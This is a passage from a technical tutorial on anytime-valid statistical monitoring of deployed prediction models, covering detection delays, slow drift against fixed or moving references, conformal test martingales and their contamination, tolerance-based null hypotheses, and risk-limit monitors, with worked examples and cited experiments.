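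An operator who knows how long the monitor will run can detect late faults sooner by using equal weights. For a planned lifetime of a million observations, each bet gets a millionth of the budget, and the delay is about 415 observations whenever the fault begins. This is shorter than the delay with slowly shrinking weights if the fault begins after 100,000 observations, but much longer if the model is wrong from the start.

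Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms has a detection delay of at least order ln t, even if it knows exactly how the data behave before and after the change. Suppose the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Divide the observations from t to 2t into windows of length d. This α is split among about t/d windows, so in at least one of them the chance of a false alarm is at most about αd/t.

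Let the fault begin at the start of that window. To catch it within the window with probability q, the monitor must respond to d faulty observations by raising the alarm probability from αd/t to q. How far they can raise it depends on the relative entropy D between the faulty and the sound distribution, and the proof gives

d × D ≥ q × ln(t/(αd)) − ln 2.

So d has to grow roughly in proportion to ln t. A finite allowance of false alarms, spread over an unlimited future, leaves very little for any one period, so the evidence needed to raise an alarm must increase the longer the monitor runs.

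The theorem concerns the worst changepoint between t and 2t, and its constant is about a quarter of the one in the formula for the weighted recursion. It therefore proves that the number of observations needed grows like ln t, but not that every monitor needs 363. Saha and Ramdas obtain a sharper bound for very strict false-alarm limits, with ln(t/d) in place of ln t. As a rough guide, their bound gives about 240 observations for the interval example. The gap between 240 and 363 is plausible because a monitor can pool the stakes of neighbouring bets rather than rely on a single bet.

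### Which changes are detectable at all

Ramdas assumes independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it, and proves when useful change detectors exist. They are useful if, for every A, there is a monitor that has an average run length of at least A and satisfies the m/A limit, and if the delay becomes negligible compared with A as A grows. Such monitors exist exactly when there is a sequential test that has a limited lifetime false-alarm probability and is certain to eventually detect any of the faults if it is present from the start.

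One half of the proof uses the restarting method. A test that detects every fault yields an e-process that grows under every fault, and restarting it at each observation gives an e-detector whose delay grows only like ln A. The other half starts with a monitor that satisfies the m/A limit and would take less than A/2 observations on average to detect a fault present from the start. The monitor's score is (A − N)/A if it raises an alarm at a time N before A, and 0 otherwise. The average score is below one half in every sound state, because early false alarms are rare, and above one half under the fault. The score therefore distinguishes the fault from the sound states using a fixed amount of data.

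Ramdas also gives a condition that an operator can check directly. There must be a list of events, each decided by a fixed number of observations, such that every fault makes at least one of them more probable than any sound state does. In the interval example, one event is enough, namely that the next outcome misses its interval. Its probability is at most 10% if the model is sound and more than 10% if the intervals are too narrow, so every such fault is detectable.

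The result strengthens the case for the m/A limit, because the equivalence fails if a monitor only has to meet an average run length requirement. For example, the monitor with the endless list of bits has a tiny delay even though no valid test can detect its fault.

The picture is different for a test of change, whose null hypothesis allows any constant behaviour. Suppose the miss rate rises from 10% to 20% after only ten observations. The record soon looks like that of a model whose intervals have always missed 20% of the time, which this null hypothesis permits. For a change after T observations, Saha and Ramdas prove that the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most

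(T × D + ln 2) / ln(1/α),

where D is the relative entropy of the old distribution from the new one, about 0.037 here. With a 1% lifetime limit and T = 10, this is 23%. More data after the change can't help, because the monitor has too little evidence of how the model behaved before.

Changes are much easier to find after the model has fit well for longer. Saha and Ramdas simulated 500 normal observations followed by a shift of one standard deviation, without telling the detector the mean before or after the shift. With an average run length of at least 1,000, the detector took an average of 17.3 observations to detect the shift. The formula ln(A)/g, which assumes that both distributions are known, gives 13.8. An earlier method based on repeated confidence sequences took 28.5.

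### Choosing between the guarantees

An average run length suits a monitor that the operator can reset after a quick check of each alarm. Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts a day and an engineer needs an hour to investigate each alarm. An average run length of 100,000 means at most about one false alarm every ten days, which is a tolerable workload. The monitor also detects a fault as quickly in its fifth year as in its first week. A lifetime limit would make it slower to detect faults each year, only to save a few hours of unnecessary work.

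A lifetime limit suits a monitor whose alarm shuts a system down, especially if restarting is slow or dangerous. A hospital can't switch off a working diagnostic system every ten days, and staff would probably disable a monitor that required it. With a 1% lifetime limit, an alarm is strong grounds for acting, even after years without one.

A lifetime limit on false alarms lengthens the wait to detect a late fault. In the table, a fault that starts after 100,000 observations takes 481 more to detect instead of 259. The difference is about half an hour at 10,000 forecasts a day but about three weeks at ten a day, and the faulty model stays in use during that time. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% would save only about 36 observations, because most of the delay comes from the monitor's age.

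Restarting the weighted recursion on a schedule would remove the penalty for age, but each restart adds up to a 1% chance of a false alarm. After 100 restarts, the limit on the expected number of false alarms reaches one, so the operator is in effect back to controlling the average run length.

An operator can also use both guarantees, since the two recursions need the same e-values and each stores only one number. The system can alert an engineer when the Shiryaev–Roberts total reaches 100,000 and shut down if the weighted total reaches 100. The engineer may then find and repair a late fault before it triggers a shutdown. After a false alarm, the engineer can reset the Shiryaev–Roberts total but should leave the weighted total running, since resetting it would add to the chance of a false shutdown.

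## How slow or late drift escapes notice

The delays calculated so far assume that a fault appears at full size and that the monitor compares new data with a fixed reference. But drift is often gradual, as when a sensor ages or customers slowly change their habits. In many monitors the reference also changes, either because it is updated with recent data or because the model keeps learning. It can then follow a slow drift so closely that the comparison shows almost none of it.

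### One drift, two references

Suppose a model's standardized errors (its forecast errors divided by their standard deviation) are normal with standard deviation 1. Their mean starts at 0 and rises by c = 0.0001 with each observation. For the delivery company, whose times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, this means the average delivery time rises by 0.03 seconds with each delivery.

Take first a fixed reference, the model's original claim that the mean error is 0. After t observations the true mean is ct, and a gambler who knows this has a growth rate of (ct)²/2. Over n observations the log wealth grows by about

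c²n³/6.

With a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms, the alarm for a model of delivery times sounds when the log of the accumulated evidence against the model reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. That takes about 1,400 observations, by which time the average delivery takes 42 seconds longer than at the start, a drift of 0.14 standard deviations.

If the reference follows 100 observations behind, the gambler can bet only on the difference between the current mean and the mean 100 observations ago. That difference stays at 0.01 however far the mean drifts, so the growth rate stays at 0.01²/2 = 0.00005, and the alarm takes 4.6/0.00005, or about 92,000 observations. By then the mean has drifted more than 9 standard deviations, and deliveries take 46 minutes longer.

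| Drift per observation | Fixed reference: observations to alarm | Drift at the alarm | Reference 100 behind: observations to alarm | Drift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 300 | 0.30 | 990 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1,400 | 0.14 | 92,000 | 9.2 |
| 0.00001 | 6,500 | 0.065 | 9.2 million | 92 |

A slower drift takes longer to detect against a fixed reference but has moved less by the time of the alarm, whereas against a moving reference it has moved further. Lengthening the moving reference's lag helps only if the drift is not too slow. With a lag of 1,000 observations, the alarm for a drift of 0.0001 comes after about 1,600 observations, but a drift of 0.00001 still takes about 93,000.

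*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a general justification for adding up growth until it reaches a threshold. It considers faults that keep changing after they begin, and sums the relative entropy between the faulty and sound distributions over successive observations. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is roughly the time this sum takes to reach the logarithm of the required average run length. A CUSUM limited to a window of recent observations achieves this delay, provided the window is longer than the delay. A monitor that keeps only the last 500 observations is therefore poorly suited to detecting a drift that takes 1,400 observations to show.

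### What the calculation idealizes

The gambler in the example knows when the drift began and how fast it grows, but this knowledge makes little difference. A gambler who makes a constant bet on a shift of about 0.1, starting some 490 observations into the drift, reaches the threshold after about 1,460 observations instead of 1,400. Nobody knows the right starting time or shift size in advance, but a gambler can spread the stake over all starting times, as the weighted recursion does, and over ten shift sizes. If the drift begins after 100,000 sound observations and one of the sizes is about right, the alarm comes after some 2,500 observations of drift, when the shift has reached 0.25 standard deviations.

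The example also treats the mean of each reference as known exactly, which matters much more. A real monitor has to estimate a moving reference from data. If it compares the average of the latest 100 errors with the average of the previous 100, the drift separates the two averages by 0.01, while chance alone typically separates them by 0.14. The figure of 92,000 observations is therefore optimistic. A fixed reference also contains sampling error, and the effect of allowing for it is discussed below.

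The errors in the example are also independent. When errors tend to persist from one observation to the next, they wander even if nothing is wrong with the model, which makes a slow drift harder to tell from chance.

With a moving reference, the gambler misses the drift only because they look at nothing but the gap between the reference and new data. A plot of the reference's own mean would show it climbing steadily. An operator with good reasons to use a moving reference can therefore record its mean over time and test those values against a fixed starting point.

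### How references come to move

Many monitors add new data to the pool they compare against. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), on drift in online retail data, describes the two common designs. One slides two adjacent windows along the stream and compares the present with the immediate past. The other compares each new block with a fixed set of data from before the drift, and takes much less computing when the data are spread over many machines.

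*Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) compares a window of recent data with an expanding baseline that admits new observations only once they are old enough. This delay protects the baseline against a sudden change, because the alarm should come before the changed data enter it. It gives less protection against a drift that takes longer than the waiting period to become visible. *TWIN* (2025) instead compares the earliest data with the most recent, in samples of about equal size.

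A reference also moves when the model adapts. A model that forecasts the average of the last 200 outcomes uses data that are on average about 100 observations old, so its forecasts trail a steady drift by about 100 observations. Its errors then behave like those in the second half of the example, even if the monitor compares them with a fixed standard.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is used for. An adaptive model whose quotes are never more than a few seconds out serves the delivery company's customers well. But a manager who relies on the monitor to detect problems with deliveries will get no alarm while deliveries become 46 minutes slower. A guardrail that learns from recent cases has the same problem. If the cases slowly become more dangerous, its forecasts may stay accurate while the risk moves far outside the range its operator originally accepted.

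*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise alarms only for severe ones, such as inputs unlike any seen before or a new relation between inputs and outcomes. This prevents many unwanted alarms, but a large change can build up through many mild ones, and the monitor may adapt to each of them without raising an alarm.

To catch slow drift, the operator can keep a fixed reference, either a frozen copy of the model that scores every outcome alongside the live one or a sample of scores from a period when the model worked well. A test on the live model's errors shows whether its current forecasts fit, and a test on the frozen copy's errors shows whether conditions have changed since the system was approved.

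The frozen copy takes computing time, and it goes out of date. It will eventually raise an alarm about changes that the live model has already handled, and someone then has to choose a new reference. Operators may prefer to refresh it on a schedule, but each refresh removes the drift so far from the comparison. In the example, refreshing it every 1,000 observations means the gambler gains only 1.7 units of log wealth per period, well short of the 4.6 needed for an alarm. If the wealth returns to 1 at each refresh, most periods will pass without an alarm. If the gambler carries the wealth forward, the alarm comes after about 2,900 observations.

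### Conformal test martingales and contamination

The example used a known distribution as its fixed reference. An operator who doesn't know how a sound model's scores should be distributed can instead test whether the distribution of scores stays the same. The usual tool is a conformal test martingale, which tests exchangeability by betting on the rank of each new score among the earlier ones.

If the first t scores are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank R from 1 to t, whatever order the earlier ones came in. Adding a random number V between 0 and 1 turns the rank into a conformal p-value,

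p = (R − 1 + V)/t,

and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The test in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) then bets on them in the same way as the earlier tests bet on PITs. A common payoff is

1 + η(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses η between −2 and 2 from earlier p-values. If the tenth score is the highest so far, p lies between 0.9 and 1, and a bet with η = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 to 1.5.

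This is consistent with the earlier result that no supermartingale using all the data can grow against exchangeability, because the gambler's bets here depend only on the p-values and so discard some of the information in the scores.

The monitor adds every new score to the pool it uses to rank the next one, so faulty scores can make later faulty scores look normal. Suppose a model produces 300 sound scores, and that after a fault every score is higher than all of those. The first faulty score ranks at the top. The 300th is ranked alongside 299 other faulty scores, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and averages 0.75. The 2,700th has an average p-value of 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a sound model. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their demonstration,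 which also has a change after about 300 observations, the average p-value jumps and then sinks back toward 0.5.

For smaller shifts, contamination of the pool limits the total evidence. If the mean rises by d standard deviations after m sound observations, then k observations later the pool's mean has covered k/(m + k) of the distance. The visible gap is d × m/(m + k), and the growth rate falls in proportion to the square of that gap. Even if monitoring never ends, the total growth is only about d²m/2. In Liang and colleagues' theory, detection is already extremely slow when the relative entropy fades like 1/k, and here it fades faster, like 1/k².

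If a shift of 0.1 follows 100 observations without drift, the total is 0.5, but an alarm requires 4.6. Saha and Ramdas's bound for tests of change limits the chance of ever detecting this shift to 26%. A test given the original distribution would detect it in about 920 observations.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports 50 runs of conformal test martingales on a classifier facing a harmful shift. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales' wealth, which measures evidence against exchangeability, didn't grow at all, because data that all come from the same shifted distribution are exchangeable. When some data from before the shift were included, more runs raised an alarm, but only a small fraction detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

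A growing pool does better against drift that never stops than a trailing window, which performs worst when drift is slow. Because the pool averages over everything since the beginning, its mean lags a steady drift by at least half of the drift so far. In the example of 0.0001 per observation, the wait rises from 1,400 to at most about 2,200 observations, if we again ignore sampling error. A growing pool performs worst when a change happens early and then persists.

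### Keeping the reference sample fixed

Ranking every new score against the same stored sample avoids contamination, but it breaks the false-alarm guarantee if done naively. With a stored sample of 100 scores, the average rank of later sound scores typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 through chance alone. This error persists because the sample never changes. A gambler who learns its direction can grow the wealth by about 0.5% per observation and will reach 100 after about 920 observations, even though nothing has happened to the model. With 1,000 stored scores, this takes about 9,200 observations. In simulations, Shaer and colleagues found such inflated false-alarm rates, which were worst for small samples.

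Their conditional conformal test martingale charges the gambler for the uncertainty. It multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η| × ε, with ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the size of the reference sample and p is the share of it below the new score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample's distribution is nowhere further than ε from the true one. In that case the penalty cancels any profit from the sample's own error, so the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α + δ.

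The penalty also cancels small real shifts. The table shows this effect for δ = 1% and normal scores, assuming that the gambler holds cash until betting is profitable and then bets perfectly, and that the sample happens to match the true distribution.

| Stored scores | Penalty ε | Smallest shift that pays, in standard deviations | Observations to detect the drift of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 7,400 |
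| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 2,000 |

Even 100 stored scores are far better here than a perfectly known reference that lags by 100 observations. In experiments by Shaer and colleagues, the conditional version was faster than the standard one when the reference sample had more than about 500 scores.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the penalty with exact odds. A sample of n scores divides the line into n + 1 gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. A gap that has already caught a score is probably a wide one, so it is more likely to catch the next. If N of the first t − 1 scores fell into a gap, the chance that score t does so as well is

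(1 + N)/(n + t).

Three stored scores create four gaps, and the next score has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, the chance for that gap rises to 2/5 and the chance for each of the others falls to 1/5. Updating the chances this way keeps random errors in the stored sample from counting as evidence of drift, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, with no extra allowance for those errors.

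Kuang and Xia's method improves on the penalty most when the sample is small. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and stored scores from 20 to 50 clean images. With 30 clean images, their method detected 80% of the corruptions within 23 images, while the standard martingale needed 61 and the conditional one needed 3,757.

Adjusting the odds lets contamination back in, though. Under a real shift the average profit shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), because the odds gradually learn the new distribution too. This is partly unavoidable. An endless stream reveals the new distribution perfectly but adds nothing to what the operator knows about the old one. For a normal mean that shifts by d from the first observation, Kuang and Xia prove that no method valid for every distribution can detect it with a probability above

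Φ(√n × d − z),

where z is 2.33 for a 1% limit. With 100 stored scores and a shift of 0.1, that is 9%, however long the monitor runs. With 1,000 it is 80%, and with 10,000 it is practically 100%. Storing more data from the sound period is therefore worth more than any refinement of the bets.

All these methods assume that the stored sample is sound. Boniece and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and provide a retrospective test for a change in the sample.

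### PITMonitor and ADWIN

PITMonitor tests for change by applying a standard conformal test martingale to PITs. It ranks each PIT among all those so far, bets with a histogram of earlier p-values, and uses the weighted recursion to allow for an unknown changepoint. Farran tested it on FriedmanDrift, which generates artificial regression data. Farran trained a neural network on 10,000 observations, then used it to make forecasts on 10,000 separate streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after.

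The comparison included seven detectors from a standard software library, all at their default settings. Four of them gave false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams. The best was ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data (here, the model's errors). When the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ too much, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

| | False alarms in 2,500 observations | Mean delay, abrupt change | Mean delay, "slow" change | Mean delay, change that spreads in three steps |
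|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor (5% lifetime limit) | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

PITMonitor stayed within its false alarm limit, but ADWIN detected drift faster in every scenario and gave fewer false alarms. Farran replies that ADWIN's guarantee applies to one window at a time, so nothing bounds its false alarms over a long run. That is correct, but a test of 2,500 sound observations can't show how much it matters.

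ADWIN did worse on the streams in Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), which each had 20,000 observations with a change in the middle. It gave false alarms in 18% of runs and missed 60% of the changes in the family of streams where a decision threshold moved. These rates are rough because each family had only ten runs, but they suggest that ADWIN's good result on FriedmanDrift depends on the data.

PITMonitor's detection rate was 96.2% in all three scenarios. The true and false alarm rates come from the same runs, and each stream stops at its first alarm, so a false alarm while the model is still sound rules out a later detection. False alarms stopped 3.8% of streams, and PITMonitor eventually raised an alarm in all the others. The detection rate therefore gives no separate measure of sensitivity, and the differences between the scenarios appear only in the delays.

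The "slow" change is also quick compared with the drift in the earlier example. It lasts 500 observations, with a constant, even mix of the old and new distributions. In effect, it is two sudden changes, each half the size. This probably explains why ADWIN's delay was 27 observations in both of the first two scenarios. PITMonitor's delay of 1,919 observations in the third suggests that its alarm usually came only after the last of the three steps.

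Farran acknowledges that the ranks lose their signal as new data fill the pool, and that a long sound period makes the histogram slow to change its bets. The method then has to detect the drift before the signal fades. The benchmark uses the same sound period in every stream, so it doesn't test how the length of that period affects detection.

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), on a system that predicts interference levels, illustrates how the speed of drift affects detection. The system's detector found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp. In two scenarios where only the load changed, and slowly, it missed the shift in about a quarter of the runs.

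### Experiments with late shifts

Liu and colleagues tested how a long sound period affects the detection of later drift, varying the period from zero to 4,000 observations in simulations and up to 8,000 in tests with images. They compared the standard martingale, the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues, and their own method. Their method keeps the fixed reference sample and the penalty but starts a new universal portfolio at every observation, with the slowly shrinking weights described earlier.

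For a sudden shift of one standard deviation, the conditional martingale's median detection delay rose from 24 observations when the shift came at the start to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The restarting portfolio's delay grew by only two to four observations each time the period before the shift grew by a factor of 2.7. When the shift came after 4,000 observations, the portfolio detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the conditional martingale took 245 to detect the same share.

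The image test used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs. The score was an image classifier's uncertainty, and the reference sample held 1,000 clean images. When corruption began after 8,000 more clean images, the restarting portfolio took a median of 51 corrupted images to detect it, and the conditional martingale took 245. Within 100 images, the portfolio detected 82% of the corruptions, and neither of the other methods detected any. The false alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit, except for the standard martingale, which reached 10% with a reference sample of 4,000.

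The portfolio was also faster when the mean drifted after a long sound period, at rates between 0.015 and 0.05 standard deviations per observation. Even the slowest drift moves the mean by one standard deviation in 67 observations, 150 times as fast as the drift in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues note that their theory covers only a shift to one fixed distribution. The constant-bet calculation above gives some reason to expect good results on slower drift too, as long as the drift outgrows the penalty.

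Kuang and Xia's method sits between the two in theory. If the shift comes after ν sound observations and the reference sample is large enough, their bound on the delay has the form

r + √(ν × r),

up to a constant, where r is roughly the delay for an immediate shift and grows slowly with ν. A sound period a hundred times as long therefore multiplies the second term by a little more than ten. That is slower growth than the proportional delay of constant bets but faster than the logarithmic delay of the restarting portfolio. On the simulated shifts of Shaer and colleagues, where the longest sound period was 4,000 observations, Kuang and Xia's method still needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale to detect 80% of shifts.

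The restarting portfolio detects drift quickly but needs a lot of computing. Even with a fast algorithm, its running time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations, and its memory use grows with the square. That is manageable for 12,000 observations but not for a system that makes 10,000 forecasts a day for years.

### Several timescales at once

Running a few detectors with different memory lengths can cover unknown faults with less computation. A detector with a short memory reacts to a large, sudden fault before it does much harm, while one with a long memory accumulates the small, steady gaps that the first discards. With a 1% false-alarm limit and a known reference, 100 observations are enough to confirm a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, and 10,000 are enough to confirm a shift of about 0.03.

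No single memory length works well in every case. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes this trade-off for a monitor that estimates the faulty distribution from past data. A long memory includes too much data from before the change, and a short one gives noisy estimates.

The detectors share one allowance for false alarms by splitting the stake, as the gambler did earlier with several bets. With five equal shares, the log wealth one detector needs to trigger the alarm by itself rises from 4.6 to 6.2. For the 90% intervals that miss 20% of the time, this increases the detection delay from 104 to about 140 observations. For the slow drift against a fixed reference, the delay increases only from 1,400 to about 1,550, because the evidence grows with the cube of the time. With a thousand detectors, it would be no more than about 1,900.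 The shares needn't be equal, so an operator most worried about one kind of fault can give its detector half the stake.

The same division works for detectors that look for different kinds of change. The payoff 1 + η(p − 0.5) responds to scores that move up or down but not to scores that spread out evenly on both sides. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, methods that bet on direction almost never detected this kind of spread within 1,000 observations, while a method that bet on distance from the middle nearly always did, as did an equal mixture of the two bets.

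Oda describes a bank of detectors that start at geometrically spaced times, such as after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 observations. They share the false-alarm allowance, for example in proportion to 1/r² for the rth detector. Half a million observations then require only ten detectors. The tenth gets about 0.6% of the allowance, so it needs an extra 5.1 units of log wealth to raise an alarm, compared with about 19 when a new bet starts at every observation. But a fault may begin hundreds of thousands of observations after the latest start, so the bets must stay small while the model fits.

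If all the detectors share a reference that lags by 100 observations, a longer memory will add up the same gap of 0.01 over more observations but won't widen it, so at least one detector needs a fixed reference.

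## Deciding how much misfit deserves an alarm

A fixed reference reveals slow drift, but it also reveals every small error the model had from the start. Suppose a model's 90% intervals miss 10.4% of the time instead of 10%, and the model makes 10,000 forecasts a day. A gambler with the right bet reaches a wealth of 100, which triggers the alarm, after about 52,000 forecasts, or five days. If the intervals miss 10.1% of the time, the alarm comes after about twelve weeks. Both alarms are correct but useless, since few operators would retrain a model over errors this small.

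A model learned from finite data normally has errors of this size. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative, because the operator is almost certain beforehand that the model deserves an alarm. Raising the threshold only delays that alarm. To prevent it, the operator has to test a hypothesis that still holds when the model is slightly wrong.

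### Testing a set of models

One such hypothesis is that the true model belongs to a given set. In the main example of Kurečka and colleagues, an agent moves along a line of cells and chooses left or right at each step. According to the model, it reaches the cell it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The operator allows an error of ten percentage points, so the null hypothesis is that every move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right actually succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%, both outside the range.

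A bet now has to be fair under every probability in the range. Suppose the agent moves right, and the gambler's bet pays 1.1 if the move succeeds and 0.4 if the agent slips. If the success rate is p, the expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.7p. It peaks at 0.995 when p = 85%, so the bet is fair across the whole range. With the wind blowing, the bet has a growth rate of 0.045. If the agent always moves right, the gambler's wealth reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% lifetime limit, after about 67 moves.

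Reverse information projection gives the fastest-growing bet. Within the range, the success rate closest to the true 95% is 85%, so the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 for a success and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 for a failure. The table gives approximate waits for moves to the right, using the best possible bet and a threshold of 20.

| True success rate | Moves to alarm, testing exactly 75% | Moves to alarm, testing 65% to 85% |
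|---|---|---|
| 80% | 430 | Probably never |
| 86% | 82 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 41 | 275 |
| 95% | 21 | 59 |

With the tolerance, detecting a large fault takes roughly three times as long, and detecting a fault just outside the tolerated range takes about 90 times as long.

The null hypothesis lets the success rate vary within the range from one move to the next, and the variation can depend on the past in any way. This simplifies the theory. The earlier hypothesis, that a machine fails at a constant rate of either 40% or 60%, caused a problem because the best ratio for a block of data wasn't an e-process. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't arise when a hypothesis lets each step's probabilities vary independently within linear limits. For any valid monitor of such a hypothesis, there is a betting monitor that never raises its alarm later.

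Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, treats the case where a single number measures the misfit. The operator chooses the largest acceptable shift, a, and a larger shift, b, that would justify action. The bet pays the probability of the outcome under b divided by its probability under a. For normal errors with a true shift of d, all measured in standard deviations, the expected payoff is

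exp((b − a)(d − a)),

which is at most 1 for every tolerated shift, not just for a itself.

Suppose the delivery company, whose times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, tolerates an average error of 1 minute and would act on 3 minutes. The growth rate is (b − a) × (d − (a + b)/2), so the wealth grows only if the true error exceeds 2 minutes. If the error is 3 minutes, the wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 100 after about 58 deliveries. An error of 1.5 minutes exceeds the tolerance, but this bet will probably never detect it. The company can detect smaller errors by splitting its stake over several values of b, some of them close to a, but even the ideal bet needs about 920 deliveries to detect an error of 1.5 minutes.

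### Why one score can miss a systematic fault

A monitor that bets against a set of models needs four components: a summary of the past, a rule that turns the summary into weights on the possible outcomes, a method that turns the weights into a fair bet, and a way to learn the rule from data. In the framework of Kurečka and colleagues, the false-alarm guarantee depends only on making the bet fair, so the weights could even come from a neural network.

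Scaling and projection are two ways of making a bet fair. Scaling divides the weights by their highest expected value under any model in the set. Projection treats the weights as a rival distribution and divides it by the closest distribution in the set. If the rival is itself in the set, projection produces no bet, but scaling usually still produces one, which loses money whenever the model is within tolerance.

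The summary of the past has a large effect on speed. The next table is for a line of 13 cells where the agent chooses left 90% of the time. The false-alarm limit is 5%, and every monitor except the ideal one has to learn its bets as it goes.

| What the bets depend on | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The coordinates of the cells | 350 |
| Only the probability the model gave to the outcome | 1,200 |
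| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The separate estimates are slow because the monitor has to estimate the wind from scratch in each cell. Coordinates let it pool evidence across cells, since the wind blows the same way everywhere.

A more serious weakness is that a monitor that records only the probability the model gave to each outcome can miss errors that cancel out on average. Suppose the agent moves left and right equally often, and the model always gives the likelier outcome a 75% chance. That outcome actually happens 95% of the time on moves to the right and 55% on moves to the left, which averages to exactly 75%. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but the recorded probabilities look just as they would if every forecast were right, so no bet on them can make money in the long run.

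Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 cases, which combined 23 simulated environments with various model errors and tolerances of 5% or 10%. Eighteen of the environments were standard Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and five were windy grids. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In all 148 cases where the environment was within the set, the false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit.

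For the faulty models, they counted only runs in which an ideal monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm. Their monitor, which splits its stake over 300 betting rules, missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for score-based monitors and 21.5% for monitors with separate estimates. On the windy grids, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of detections. Most of the artificial errors were drastic, such as swapping the most and least likely outcomes, which may explain why the methods often tied. The results therefore provide little evidence about faults just outside the tolerance, where the earlier calculation gives the longest waits.

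### Putting a limit on losses

An operator may care more about how often the model's decisions turn out badly than about whether its probabilities are right. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model's risk, meaning its expected loss, has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The loss can be any bounded measure, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. If a classifier separates two kinds of object well, its error rate may hardly change when one kind falls from 70% of cases to 30%. The test doesn't raise an alarm for a harmless shift like this.

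The method compares two confidence bounds. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound on the original risk, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the current risk. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

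Uncertainty about the original risk adds to the tolerance. Suppose a classifier got 10% of 1,000 stored examples wrong, and the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points. With a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the original error rate could be as high as 14.3%, so the alarm should sound only once the current rate is provably above 19.3%. With 10,000 examples, this threshold falls to 16.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when the losses vary little.

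For data that keep drifting, they test the running risk, which is the average expected loss since monitoring began. A long good record can then offset a recent failure. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 forecasts and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes about another 3,333 forecasts to pass 15%, even without statistical uncertainty.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the expected loss stays within a limit at every moment. For a loss z between 0 and 1 and a limit ε, the gambler multiplies the wealth by

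1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ lies between 0 and 1/ε and depends only on earlier losses. The earlier bet on missed intervals has this form, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10/9. The same formula also covers partial losses, such as the share of a patient's symptoms that a model fails to predict.

One of the two hypotheses can be true while the other is false. If a model errs 12% of the time at night and 6% by day, and makes equal numbers of forecasts in each period, its average error rate is 9%. That is within a 10% limit on the running risk, but the night-time rate breaks a 10% limit that applies at every moment. To detect the night-time violation, the gambler would have to bet only at night.

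Timans and colleagues set both the risk limit and the false-alarm limit at 10%. One test used a satellite image classifier trained on 11 years of data and monitored over the next five, as land use changed. Another used a model of a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out. In both, comparing the average loss with the risk limit gave too many false alarms. The betting monitor was the fastest of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. The researchers ran it on many settings of each model at once, but the guarantee covers each setting separately, so it doesn't protect an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting still looks safe.

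Both kinds of risk monitor need to know what actually happened, and in some uses the outcome arrives months later or never.

### Adapting to mild shifts

The monitor in *WATCH* adapts to mild changes in the inputs instead of fixing a tolerance. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis from patients' records. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, a conformal test martingale may raise an alarm even though the model handles young adults well.

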